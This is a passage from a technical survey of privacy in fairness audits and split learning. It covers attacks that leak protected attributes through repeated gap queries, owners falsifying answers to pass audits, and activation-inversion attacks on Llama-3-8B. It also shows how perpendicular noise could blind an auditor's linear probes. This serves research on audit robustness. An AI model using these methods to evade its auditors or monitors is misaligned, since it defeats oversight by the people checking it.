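In some fairness audits, each record is already split between two parties. Checking whether a lender approves Black and white applicants equally often requires matching its decisions to the applicants' race, which the lender may not have on file. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, describe the usual arrangement in finance. A lender can't ask about race when it decides on credit, yet it must show that its decisions do not discriminate. Its model developers therefore work without the protected attribute (race, sex or another characteristic that the law protects). A separate compliance team holds that attribute and tells the developers how their model treats each group. An outside auditor, a regulator or a survey company could take the compliance team's place.

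When another party holds the protected attribute, a fairness audit has the same data layout as vertical federated learning. The model owner, such as a lender, has the features and the decisions. The other party has the protected attribute, such as race, for the same people, and this column takes the place of the label. The lender could learn people's race from what the other party sends back. The other party could learn whom the lender refused, and perhaps details of their finances. Either could also learn who appears in the other's records. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's AI Act requires fairness monitoring but allows data such as ethnicity to be used for it only under strict privacy measures.

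The same arrangement occurs in training. In *FairVFL* (2022), some platforms supply the features and separate ones hold the protected attributes. *Achieving Model Fairness in Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) argues that feature parties cannot infer the attribute from the messages they receive, because infinitely many groupings would produce the same messages. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because attackers who recovered labels from summed gradients also faced many possible solutions and could rule out most of them.

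### How one changed decision reveals a person's group

The simplest fairness statistic is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. Suppose a model approves 30 of the 60 people in group one and 16 of the 40 in group two. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.1. The owner now changes one person's decision from refusal to approval and asks for the gap again:

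| The person belongs to | Group one's rate | Group two's rate | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 31/60 = 0.517 | 0.400 | 0.117 |
| Group two | 0.500 | 17/40 = 0.425 | 0.075 |

The owner has learned one person's race from only two statistics that the auditor sent about 100 people. Hamman and colleagues note that a single query is enough if the model approves only the target, because the gap is then 1/60 or −1/40, depending on the target's race. Such a model would look odd, but two models that differ in one decision have almost the same accuracy.

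To find everyone's group, the owner can treat each answer as an equation. Let $h_i(x_j)$ be model $i$'s output for person $j$, and let $N_1$ and $N_0$ be the sizes of the larger and smaller groups. Then

$$\text{gap}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_i(x_j)\,v_j,\qquad v_j=\begin{cases}1/N_1 & \text{if } j \text{ is in the larger group}\\ -1/N_0 & \text{if } j \text{ is in the smaller group}\end{cases}$$

With $n$ people, $n$ independent queries determine every $v_j$. The owner needs far fewer if one group is small. It first subtracts the answers it would have received if every $v_j$ were $1/N_1$. The differences depend only on the members of the smaller group, so the vector left to find is zero almost everywhere. Compressed sensing, a set of methods for finding such vectors, then needs on the order of $N_0\log(n/N_0)$ queries.

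Hamman and colleagues tested this attack on Adult, a set of US census records, using 100 people, about a tenth of them Black. They made each new model by adding a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to the original model's probabilities. Forty queries revealed everyone's race. With 25 queries, the attack's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. For 1,000 people, 400 queries revealed everyone's race, and 300 gave an accuracy of 79%.

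The attack works only if the owner knows whose records are in the test set and can choose the model's outputs for them, and the auditor keeps using the same set. The auditor's answers must also be precise. In groups of 6,000 and 4,000 people, one changed decision moves the gap by at most 0.00025, which rounding to two decimal places would usually hide. However, the owner could still make the change visible by first changing other decisions until the gap sits at a rounding boundary.

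Precise answers can reveal several people's groups at once. If a model gives three people scores of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and everyone else zero, an owner that knows the group sizes can calculate group one's total score from the gap. A total of 0.101 means the first and third people belong to group one.

If an audit reports only the size of the gap, without its sign, the owner can still sort people into two groups. Knowing one person's protected attribute is then enough to tell which group is which. An equal opportunity audit compares approval rates only among people who would have repaid, so it exposes the protected attribute of only those people.

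### Hiding the answer in noise

Hamman and colleagues propose a defence that adds random noise to each gap, so that changing one person's protected attribute has only a limited effect on the probability of any set of answers. This is differential privacy applied to a single column. A smaller $\epsilon$ means a stricter limit and more noise.

The standard way of setting the noise assumes the worst possible dataset, one in which a group has only two members and each member has a huge effect on the gap. Smooth sensitivity uses the actual group sizes instead, with a correction so that the amount of noise doesn't itself reveal too much. For $m$ queries, it is

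the larger of two numbers, $S=\max(S_1,S_2)$, where

$$S_1=m\Big(\tfrac{1}{N_0}+\tfrac{1}{N_1+1}\Big),\qquad S_2=m\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{n-1}\Big)\exp\Big(-\tfrac{(N_0-2)\,\epsilon}{6m}\Big)$$

$S_1$ is the most that the $m$ answers together can change if one person switches group. $S_2$ is the largest such change in the worst case, reduced according to how many people would have to switch group before that case arose. The compliance team then multiplies $6S/\epsilon$ by a draw from the Cauchy distribution, whose absolute value is greater than 1 half the time, and adds the result to each gap.

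With groups of 60 and 40, two queries and $\epsilon=1$, $S$ is 0.083 and the multiplier is 0.5, so half the answers would be off by more than 0.5. That makes them useless when the true gap is 0.1. With groups of 6,000 and 4,000, the multiplier falls to 0.005 and the audit works well. The standard method's typical error is about 0.7 in both cases because it ignores the group sizes. More queries increase the error substantially even in the larger groups, where forty would raise the multiplier to 0.1.

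On the 100 Adult records with 40 queries, Hamman and colleagues report these average errors in the gap:

| $\epsilon$ | Error, smooth sensitivity | Error, standard method | Accuracy of the attack, smooth sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.660 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.237 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.028 | 67% |
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The reported errors for smooth sensitivity are far smaller than the formula implies. At $\epsilon=10$, the multiplier is at least 0.95 however the 100 people are divided into groups, yet the reported error is 0.012. The experiment therefore probably used less noise than the proof requires, and the table doesn't show how much error the guarantee adds.

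The attack's failure at that noise level does not show that people were safe, because the attack changed each score by at most 0.1. An owner that reversed a person's decision would move the gap by about 0.1 if the person was Black and by about 0.01 in the opposite direction if the person was white. Errors of 0.012 would seldom hide that difference.

### Computing the statistic without sharing the columns

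Secure computation lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their data. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) uses it to let a regulator certify a model as fair. Each user splits their protected attribute into two random-looking numbers, as VMask does with weights, and sends one to the model owner and the other to the regulator. Users also send the regulator their other data. The model owner and the regulator then jointly test the model and learn whether it passed.

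The owner does not learn anyone's protected attribute and the regulator does not learn the model, as long as both follow the protocol and do not combine the numbers they hold. The regulator still sees the users' other features and true outcomes. Kilbertus and colleagues say that hiding these too would double the computation. On five datasets of 512 to 65,536 records, certification took between 250 and 827 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting work that the parties can do in advance.

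The arithmetic adds little error, but the protocol tests only a proxy for the fairness rule. The rule requires one group's approval rate to be at least a set percentage of the other's, while the protocol limits the covariance between the protected attribute and the model's raw score, the number it compares with zero to reach a decision. Halving all of a linear model's weights halves this covariance without changing any decisions. One of the training methods that Kilbertus and colleagues tried met the limit by shrinking the weights.

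Secure computation also doesn't protect the result, and even a pass or a fail can reveal a person's group. In the example above, the ratio of approval rates is $0.4/0.5=0.8$, which just passes the 80% rule. If the owner approves one more person, the ratio falls to 0.774 and the model fails if that person is from group one, or rises to 0.85 and the model passes if they are from group two. An owner that certifies its model on its own customers could therefore look for models at the threshold and learn people's groups by changing one person's decision at a time. It couldn't do this with a test set that only the regulator has seen.

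### Measuring race at LinkedIn, Meta and Airbnb

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that LinkedIn uses to check its ranking models. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. For the rest, the company uses census tables to estimate the probability of each of six categories from surname and postcode. One team holds these probabilities, and the product team holds the model's results. The teams match their records under encryption, and the first team computes weighted averages of results that it cannot read. The product team decrypts only the average for each race and its margin of error.

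The first team sees race probabilities without names, and the product team sees no individual's race. This separation depends partly on good conduct, because both teams belong to the same company and the first must delete its original table. If the first team kept a copy, it could identify a member's row when a rare surname in a small postcode produced distinctive probabilities, but it would not see that member's results.

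LinkedIn also protects the survey answers by randomly replacing 5.26% of them with a different category ($\epsilon=4.5$). Osoba and colleagues admit that this protection is weak by itself. To guard against owners who compare successive answers, they require legal approval and minimum group sizes, and ban certain measurements. For members who didn't answer the survey, such an attack would reveal only an estimate that anyone with their surname and postcode could make.

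Encryption adds almost no error; on artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003. Uncertain estimates of race matter far more because they shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose half the members have a 70% chance of being in group one, the other half have a 30% chance, and the true approval rates are 0.5 for group one and 0.4 for group two. If approval depends only on a person's true group, the weighted averages are 0.458 and 0.442, so the measured gap is 0.016 instead of 0.1. LinkedIn found no statistically significant differences between groups in two ranking systems, but this method could miss a moderate difference.

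In July 2022, Axios' *Meta to study race of Instagram users* (2022) reported that Meta planned to survey users about their race. According to Meta (2021), the polling company YouGov administers the survey, and three universities and the privacy company Oasis Labs hold the protected data. Meta says that it cannot link an answer to a user. According to Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI*, only the model's owner learns the measurements, so the outside organisations protect the data but do not audit the model.

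In Airbnb's simpler arrangement, a partner looks at users' photos and first names, records the race they suggest, and removes everything that links this record to an account before a team at Airbnb receives it. The partner therefore sees identifiable people, and the audit measures perceived race, which may be what matters when hosts turn guests away.

### Handing over disguised records once

*P2NIA* (Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) replaces repeated queries with a single exchange. The auditor tells the platform which protected attribute and how many records it wants. The platform runs some of its own records through the model, disguises them together with the predictions, and hands over the resulting table. The platform must already hold the protected attribute, so the scheme doesn't help a lender that has no data on race. It also reverses the privacy problem, because the platform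 learns nothing new about anyone while the auditor receives features, true outcomes and predictions based on real customers.

In the local version, the platform randomly changes values in every column, as LinkedIn does with its survey answers. The auditor knows the probability of a change and can correct for it. For instance, if each yes-or-no value stays the same with probability 0.75 and 60% of the resulting values are "yes", the true share is 70%, because $0.75\times0.7+0.25\times0.3=0.6$. In the synthetic version, the platform measures how often certain combinations of values occur, adds noise, and generates artificial people who match. It preserves the combinations of protected attribute, outcome and prediction, so the data still shows the gap for that attribute, though it may not show gaps for others.

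Bourrée and colleagues' main tests used $\epsilon=10$. Synthetic data gave much smaller errors than a black-box audit, and local data did about as well as the black-box audit or better. But $\epsilon=10$ is a loose privacy guarantee. Randomizing one yes-or-no column at that level changes about one value in 22,000, so the platform would have to split $\epsilon$ across all the columns to hide much. The errors grew when $\epsilon$ was smaller.

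The black-box auditor in these tests was also a weak baseline, because it made up people by choosing each characteristic uniformly at random. In a more realistic example, an auditor tested a model of Californian incomes on people from another US state. Its estimate of the gap was off by 0.13 on average, when the true gap was 0.01. Real records from the right population help an auditor, even if the main tests exaggerate how much.

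### When the owner knows who is in which group

P2NIA also relies on the platform to report its model's predictions honestly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists P2NIA among the schemes that a dishonest owner could cheat by tampering with data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies a related trick, in which the owner gives the auditor real records selected to make an unfair model look fair.

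An owner that knows people's groups can hide an excess gap by falsifying only a few of its answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that hiding an excess gap of $\delta$ takes at least $\delta N_0$ false answers, where $N_0$ is the size of the smaller group. With 200 people in each group, two false answers can hide an excess of 0.01. In the earlier example, approving two more people from group two would halve the gap from 0.1 to 0.05. Leaked attributes therefore threaten the audit as well as people's privacy, because the owner can use them to choose which answers to falsify.

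If the auditor already knows the model's true answers for 20 of the 400 people, and the owner can't tell which 20, an owner who falsifies two answers has only about a 10% chance of being caught. Godinot and colleagues therefore make the owner answer for a much larger set of people. The auditor retrieves the answers it wants through a cryptographic protocol that hides which ones it took. The owner must then falsify many more answers to be confident of passing the audit, which makes the falsification easier to detect.

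If an auditor keeps reporting exact fairness gaps on the same people, the reports leak protected attributes to the model owner even when the audit set is hidden. When changing one person's decision moves the gap, the owner learns that the person is in the set and which group they belong to.

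## Whether noise protects an audit as it protects training

Noise can hide labels from a feature party while the joint model still learns. It is less clear whether noise can hide people's records from an auditor and still leave the audit's answers useful. That depends on how often the auditor sees each record and whether the audit is about an average or a single case.

### Noise on returned gradients

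In the advertising example, the advertiser can return $\tilde g_i = g_i+\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is random noise with a mean of zero. The noisy gradient is unbiased, meaning that it equals $g_i$ on average. The platform only multiplies the returned gradients by its own derivatives and adds them up, so its weight gradient is unbiased too. The noise adds an error to each training step, but the errors partly cancel over many steps. If every step moves a weight one unit in the right direction with a random error of about 10 units, then 10,000 steps move it 10,000 units with an error of about 1,000.

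The simplest choice is isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Li and colleagues tested it on the ISIC skin images, where each returned gradient has 1,600 numbers. They set the noise's total variance to $t$ times the squared length of the longest gradient in the batch. Even with $t$ above 20, the cosine leak AUC stayed above 0.9. At $t=20$ the noise vector is about 4.5 times as long as the longest gradient, but it is spread over 1,600 directions. Its typical size along any one of them is $\sqrt{20/1600}$, or about 0.11, times the length of the longest gradient. The cosine attack uses only the direction that separates the classes, and nearly all the noise lies in other directions.

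Li and colleagues' second method, max-norm, adds noise only along each gradient's own line. It multiplies $g_i$ by $1+\sigma_i\xi$, where $\xi$ is a standard normal draw and

$$\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{\|g_{\max}\|^2}{\|g_i\|^2}-1}$$

This gives every noisy gradient the same expected squared length as the longest one in the batch, $g_{\max}$. In the earlier example, the buyer's gradient was nine times as long as the non-buyer's, so $\sigma_i$ is 8.9 for the non-buyer. The non-buyer's gradient then changes direction about 46% of the time, so an attacker can't reliably compare directions. The buyer's gradient, the longest, gets no noise. If every buyer had the same predicted probability, their gradients would have the same length, and an attacker could find them by looking for repeated lengths. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unknown attacks might break max-norm. Max-norm also has no setting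 that trades accuracy for privacy.

### Marvell

Marvell, their third method, chooses the noise by solving an optimisation problem. The label party looks for the noise distributions, one for each class, that minimise the leak AUC of the best possible attacker:

$$\min_{\text{noise}}\;\max_{r}\;\mathrm{AUC}(r)$$

Here $r$ is any rule for scoring a gradient. This is hard to compute, so Marvell minimises an upper bound. Let $\tilde P_1$ and $\tilde P_0$ be the distributions of noisy gradients for positive and negative records. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how easily samples from one distribution can be told from samples of another. If $\kappa$ is the sum of the divergences in both directions and is below 4, then

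$$\max_r \mathrm{AUC}(r)\le\frac12+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}-\frac{\kappa}{8}$$

For $\kappa=0.04$ the bound is $0.5+0.1-0.005=0.595$. The proof shows that no threshold can make the true positive rate exceed the false positive rate by more than $\sqrt\kappa/2$, here 10 percentage points. The bound is the largest area under any ROC curve that obeys this limit. The bound is somewhat pessimistic. For two normal distributions with equal spread and the same $\kappa$, the best attacker's AUC is 0.556.

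Unlimited noise would reduce the leak AUC to 0.5 but stop the model from learning. Marvell therefore limits the average variance of the noise to $s\|\Delta g\|^2$, where $\Delta g$ is the difference between the mean gradients of the two classes and $s$ is a setting. Li and colleagues assume that each class's gradients form a round, normally distributed cloud. The clouds' centres differ only along $\Delta g$, so noise in that direction makes them overlap most effectively. With $s=4$ and 1,600 dimensions, putting all the noise along $\Delta g$ gives it a standard deviation of twice the distance between the centres. Spreading the noise evenly across all dimensions would give it a standard deviation along $\Delta g$ of only 0.05 times that distance. Some evenly spread noise can still help if one cloud is wider than the other, and Marvell adds it only to the narrower one.

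Li and colleagues trained more than 20 models for each adjustable method on each dataset, and compared leak AUC with the model's loss and AUC on new records. On both ISIC and the Criteo advertising data, Marvell almost always leaked less than isotropic noise at the same model quality. Against the cosine attack on ISIC, Marvell reduced the leak AUC to about 0.6. It also protected the gradients at the feature party's first layer. Max-norm matched Marvell and sometimes leaked less, but only at the single level of accuracy it provides.

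These measurements treat each batch separately, but training uses each record again in every pass through the data. If the noise is twice as large as the distance between the class means, and nothing else varies, the best attacker has an AUC of 0.64 from one gradient. An attacker who could average independent noisy gradients for the same record would reach an AUC of 0.87 after ten passes and above 0.999 after a hundred. This assumes that the attacker can identify $\Delta g$ in each pass and that the underlying gradients change little. Li and colleagues leave open whether old gradients would help a real attacker.

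### Hiding the label instead of the person

Li and colleagues measured leak AUC because they considered differential privacy unsuited to the problem. They describe differential privacy as concealing whether a record contributed to a total. But the platform knows who is in each batch and needs a gradient for each person, so the advertiser cannot conceal anyone's contribution in a total.

Label differential privacy avoids this difficulty by protecting only the label. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, define it for a randomised procedure $M$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's label. In its simplest form, the requirement is that for every set of outputs $S$,

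$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

The output can be a finished model or the whole sequence of messages between the parties. The guarantee holds even if the platform knows everyone in the batch, so Li and colleagues' objection does not rule it out. But it is weaker than it appears. Wu and colleagues cite a result by Sun and colleagues in which a feature party inferred labels with an AUC of 0.75 even though $\epsilon$ was only 0.5.

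Wu and colleagues prove that no value of $\epsilon$ above zero puts a general limit on the accuracy of label inference. Suppose 10,000 users have identical features and all of them buy. The advertiser flips each label with probability 47.5%, which gives $\epsilon=0.1$. About 5,250 of the noisy labels are still "bought", so a model trained on them learns that such users buy, and the platform can guess all 10,000 labels correctly. Changing any one person's label would have made almost no difference to the model.

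The guarantee instead limits the attacker's advantage over the Bayes classifier, which makes the best possible guess from the features alone. This advantage is at most

$$1-\frac{2}{1+e^{\epsilon}}$$

The limit is 5 percentage points for $\epsilon=0.1$, 24 for 0.5 and 46 for 1. At $\epsilon=5$ it is 99 points, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

The experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=0.1$, one training method produced a model that was right on 87.6% of new images and 86.9% of its own training images. An attacker could infer most training labels by running the model, but could do equally well on images the model had never seen. This method started with knowledge from other data, and methods without it were right less than 20% of the time, so the private labels contributed little. On a large Criteo click log, an attack with almost 97% accuracy had a negative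 advantage at moderate values of $\epsilon$. Its accuracy was high because very few people click, and its advantage was negative because the Bayes classifier does better.

A guarantee that permits 97% accuracy may be useless to an advertiser that wants to conceal who bought. It still has some value for the users, because it limits what the platform learns from their own purchases.

### Compressing gradients

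With gradient compression, the label party sends only the gradient entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. This saves bandwidth, and some researchers also use it as a defence. It cannot hide labels when the top model only adds its inputs together, because the negative entry that reveals the label is as large in absolute value as all the others combined. In the earlier example of $(0.2,\ 0.5,\ -0.7)$, keeping only the largest entry would leave $-0.7$.

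Jiang and colleagues tested compression and Laplace noise against their Label Enumeration Attack. The attack matches clusters of records to labels by comparing simulated gradients with the first real one. Noise at a level of 0.1 significantly reduced the joint model's accuracy, but the attack remained accurate. Compression had little effect on the attack for the breast cancer and loan records, though stronger compression made it less accurate on handwritten digits.

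The attack still works under noise because, with two classes, it needs only one bit from the gradient. Noise can make both possible assignments match the real gradient less well without changing which one matches better. The attack fails only when the noise is strong enough to reverse that order, and noise that strong may also ruin the model.

### Noise that cancels

The label party can avoid the drop in accuracy if it can remove the noise afterwards. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for a client that fine-tunes a large model on someone else's server. The server receives the texts and runs the model, while the client keeps the labels and computes the loss. With LoRA, the client only needs the server to return the gradient with respect to the added matrices.

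The server calculates that gradient by multiplying the client's gradient $g$ by fixed derivatives, so the calculation is linear. For any noise vector $z$,

$$\mathrm{backprop}(g)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{backprop}(g+z)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{backprop}(g-z)$$

The client sends $g+z$ to one server and $g-z$ to another, then averages the replies so that the noise cancels exactly. In a test with very large noise, a classifier trained on what one server received was right at most 50.4% of the time on a balanced test set.

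If one server handles both requests, it can add them and recover $g$. Zmushko and colleagues therefore split $g$ into several random vectors and keep secret the multipliers needed to recombine them. This still looks fragile with only two vectors, because a server that received both would need to find just one number, the ratio of the multipliers. It could try values until the gradients fell into two opposite groups.

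Their full method, P3EFT, also protects the activations. It trains several sets of added matrices, combines their outputs with secret weights, and penalises any set whose activations predict the labels alone. The table gives results for LLaMA-2 7B on film-review sentiment and on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The leak is the highest score that any of three attacks reached during training, where 50 is about what guessing would give:

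| Method | Accuracy, sentiment | Leak, sentiment | Accuracy, questions | Leak, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.4 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 85.5 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 97.1 | 83.6 | 95.2 | 66.6 |
| P3EFT | 95.8 | 68.9 | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| New classifier on the unchanged model | 94.6 | 59.1 | 77.0 | 53.3 |

P3EFT protects labels less well than the sentiment figures suggest. A simple classifier trained on the unchanged model's activations was right 94.6% of the time. The server has the model and the reviews, so with some labelled reviews of its own it could train such a classifier and infer most of the client's labels. The question task is a better test because the unchanged model is much less accurate on it.

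Zmushko and colleagues also tried a method with label differential privacy on the sentiment task, with another language model, DeBERTa. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the accuracy was 85.0% and the leak was 64.9. At $\epsilon=0.2$ the accuracy rose to 92.3% and the leak to 97.2. This is the pattern Wu and colleagues describe, in which a model that predicts well also reveals the labels of its training records.

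### When the auditor can ask again

Training works with noisy gradients because errors average out over many steps. An auditor can also use averaging to reduce the noise. If an owner adds fresh, independent noise to every answer, averaging $T$ answers to the same query reduces the error by a factor of about $\sqrt T$.

Some kinds of noise disappear faster. Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVEE*, designed a defence against attacks that infer features from a joint model's confidence scores, such as the bank that solved for an applicant's deposit. A trusted coordinator changes the scores before the bank sees them but keeps their order, so the predicted class stays the same. With $K$ classes, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal intervals and assigns higher intervals to higher scores. It then draws $u_j$ at random from the interval $[L_j,U_j]$ of class $j$ and releases

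$$p_j=c_j(1+\sigma u_j)-\frac{2}{K}$$

where $c_j$ is the true score and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise.

An attacker knows each class's interval from the order of the scores. It requests the same prediction $T$ times, keeps the lowest value of $p_j$, and assumes that the draw behind it was $L_j$. The expected error is

$$\frac{c_j\,\sigma}{K(1+\sigma L_j)(T+1)}$$

so it falls as $1/T$. With true scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and $\sigma=1$, the expected errors are 0.025 and 0.067 after three queries, and 0.001 and 0.003 after 99. The lowest value is more informative than the average because the noise has a hard limit that some draws nearly reach. Normal and Laplace noise have no such limit. Madabushi and colleagues simulated up to 1,000 repeated queries for one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 prediction, and the errors closely followed the formula.

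Several of PRIVEE's tests used noise of about $\sigma=4.8$. With ten classes, the highest score's multiplier is then between 5.32 and 5.8, so an attacker who knows the method can determine that score to within 9% from a single answer. With 100 classes, the attacker can determine it to within 1%. The headline results do not reflect this. PRIVEE raised the error of the generator attack on MNIST from 0.1 to about 20, which is possible only if the guesses lie far outside the range of real pixel values. The attack probably treated the altered scores as the true ones. An attacker could at least limit its guesses to possible pixel values, and could also correct for the known range of multipliers.

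Madabushi and colleagues recommend a query budget. In the two-class example, the coordinator could answer the same query at most six times while keeping the attacker's chance of learning the score of 0.2 to within 0.01 at 50% or less.

Another option is to fix the noise for each input, for example by computing it from the input and a secret key. Repeating a query then returns the same answer and reveals nothing new. But the bank could change the applicant's income by one unit, which would produce new noise and almost the same true scores. The bank could get around a budget the same way, unless the budget counts queries about a person instead of identical inputs.

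With fixed noise, an auditor can still accurately estimate the average score over 10,000 different users, because each user's noise is independent. Repeating a query about one conversation does not remove the noise, however, because the noise is the same each time.

When the auditor writes the prompts itself, it already knows the inputs, so the noise doesn't protect anyone's text. When the activations come from users' conversations, the auditor hasn't seen the texts and can't resubmit them to average out the noise. It gets new noise only if the owner reruns the stored records on request, and the owner can avoid this by keeping one noisy copy. That copy may still give the auditor several noisy views of the same text, because it can include activations from several layers.

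### Noise on a language model's activations

Dong and colleagues tested whether noise could stop their translation attack, which trains a second model to turn activations back into text. They used mental health prompts and activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. To measure how much the noise hurt the model's performance, they had it continue from the noisy activations to answer MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%.

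| Defence | Effect on the model's answers | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Storing weights with 8 or 4 bits (quantisation) | None at 8 bits, slight at 4 | Almost none |
| Setting at least 70% of each activation to zero (dropout) | Close to guessing | Similarity to the original still above 70 out of 100 |
| Noise of size 0.01 on the input embeddings | Score below 40% | Almost none |
| Noise of size 0.05 or more on the input embeddings | Reduced to guessing | Defeated |
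| Laplace noise on the activations, $\epsilon=5{,}000$ | Mild loss | None |

None of the defences stopped the attack without badly damaging the model. But the dropout result is less alarming than it looks, because the similarity score compares meaning. Elsewhere in Dong and colleagues' results, similarity scores between 68 and 77 corresponded to token F1 scores of only about 28 to 43. An attacker at that level might learn what a prompt was about but would not recover its text.

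The Laplace test offers hardly any formal privacy. A guarantee with $\epsilon=5{,}000$ allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to $e^{5000}$. Dong and colleagues also scaled the noise to the range of a single number, after limiting each number to between $-200$ and 200. An activation has 4,096 numbers, so $\epsilon$ for a whole activation is 4,096 times larger. At $\epsilon=1$ for each number, the noise would have a scale of 400, twice the largest value allowed.

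Even the lowest level of Laplace noise tested stopped token basis selection, the search that uses the model's weights, from recovering any meaningful text. The translation attack tolerates noise better, and an auditor that can query the model through the same defence could train its translator on noisy activations. An auditor that has the weights may therefore need to use the translation attack, even though it was designed for an auditor without them.

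These tests come from a setting where one company runs the first layers and another must continue from the noisy activations. In an audit, the owner can use the exact activations to answer its users and send the auditor a noisy copy, so lower MMLU scores don't matter. The auditor's tools still have to work on the noisy copy, and there seem to be no published measurements of how much noise probes or similar tools tolerate.

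Linear probes could probably tolerate quite a lot of noise. Noise $\eta$ on the activation changes a probe's score, $w\cdot h+b$, by $w\cdot\eta$. If $w$ has length 1 and the noise is isotropic with standard deviation $\tau$ in each coordinate, the score's noise also has standard deviation $\tau$, however many dimensions there are. Suppose dangerous and harmless requests have average scores 10 apart, each with a spread of 3. The probe's AUC is then 0.99. Noise with $\tau=3$ lowers it only to 0.95, although the noise vector in 4,096 dimensions is about 192 long. Isotropic noise fails against the cosine attack for the same reason.

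An owner that knows the probe can go further and add noise only in directions perpendicular to $w$. This leaves the score unchanged and can hide everything else in the activations. Marvell does the opposite and puts noise in the direction that the receiver wants to read. With enough perpendicular noise, the activations give the auditor practically no more information than the score alone, so an auditor searching for problems that no existing probe detects would find nothing.

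### Noise on a released statistic

Noise costs much less when the auditor needs only a total or an average. Suppose it may learn a group's approval rate but not any person's decision. In a group of $n$ people, one changed decision moves the rate by $1/n$. The owner adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|x|/b}$, with scale

$$b=\frac{1}{n\epsilon}$$

Moving the true rate by $1/n$ changes the density of any answer by a factor of at most $e^{(1/n)/b}=e^{\epsilon}$, as differential privacy requires. For $\epsilon=1$ the errors are:

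| Group size | Laplace scale | Half of answers are off by more than | One in 20 is off by more than | Sampling error at a 50% approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.07 points | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 0.05 | 3.5 points | 15 points | 11 points |

The last column gives the standard error the auditor would have without privacy noise if the group were a random sample of a larger population. For 1,000 people, the privacy noise is negligible by comparison. For 20 people, it adds substantial error to an already poor estimate. These figures assume that everyone's group is fixed and known to whoever adds the noise. If group membership is secret, the noise must also hide the effect of a person switching groups, which smooth sensitivity addresses.

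A signal about one person has no such advantage, because $n$ is 1 and the noise scale at $\epsilon=1$ is as large as the difference between refusal and approval. In PRIVEE's comparison with differential privacy, adding noise to each prediction's confidence scores at $\epsilon=0.5$ lowered accuracy on MNIST by 64 percentage points. For CIFAR-10, Madabushi and colleagues list a 44-point gain for a model that was already 76% accurate, which is impossible, so they presumably meant a loss.

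Repeated queries weaken the protection of statistics too. If the owner adds fresh noise each time, the privacy parameters add up, so 100 answers with $\epsilon=1$ guarantee only $\epsilon=100$. Sending the same noisy answer again doesn't weaken the guarantee, but a new version of the model requires a new answer. To release 40 approval rates with a total of $\epsilon=1$, the owner must multiply each noise scale by 40. The scale becomes 0.04 for the group of 1,000, so an auditor might still detect a large disparity, but it becomes 2 for the group of 20, which is useless for a rate between 0 and 1.

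Training and auditing also differ in who benefits from the errors. An advertiser that adds noise to gradients wants the joint model to work. An owner that adds noise to its own audit results may prefer a particular answer, and the auditor cannot tell whether it drew the noise once or chose among several draws. With $\epsilon=1$, an owner that drew the noise ten times and reported the most favourable result would typically improve its reported approval rate by 10 percentage points for the group of 20, but by only 0.2 points for the group of 1,000. The auditor could prevent this by supplying part of the randomness itself, provided it could also check that the owner used it.

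## How much an audit loses when the auditor sees less

An owner can also protect people's records by withholding signals instead of adding noise to them. It can show fewer layers, answer fewer queries, or release only results. Casper and colleagues describe one way to do the last of these, in which auditors write their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the owner runs them on the real ones. How much an audit loses from such limits depends on what the auditor must find out.

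### Varying access, queries and probe size

Goyal and colleagues measured the loss in three audit tasks. They simulate the auditor with a probe, in this case a small neural network that they train to carry out the audit, and vary three resources:

- **Model access**, which they count from the output inward. At the lowest level the probe sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the numerical score behind the answer, and the one after that adds the hidden layer closest to the output. Each further level adds a layer closer to the input.
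- **Data**, the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Compute**, the number of adjustable weights in the probe.

The researchers train a probe for every combination of the three resources and repeat each one 64 times with different random choices. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor could trade one resource for another, for example by asking more questions to make up for seeing fewer layers.

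### Estimating a fairness gap

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each has three hidden layers and takes five numbers as input, one of which marks a person's group. They rewarded unequal treatment when training some classifiers and penalised it when training others, which produced a wide range of demographic parity gaps. The probe estimated the gap from a classifier's answers to between 4 and 100 queries.

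Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 weights. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so seeing the inner layers should add little.

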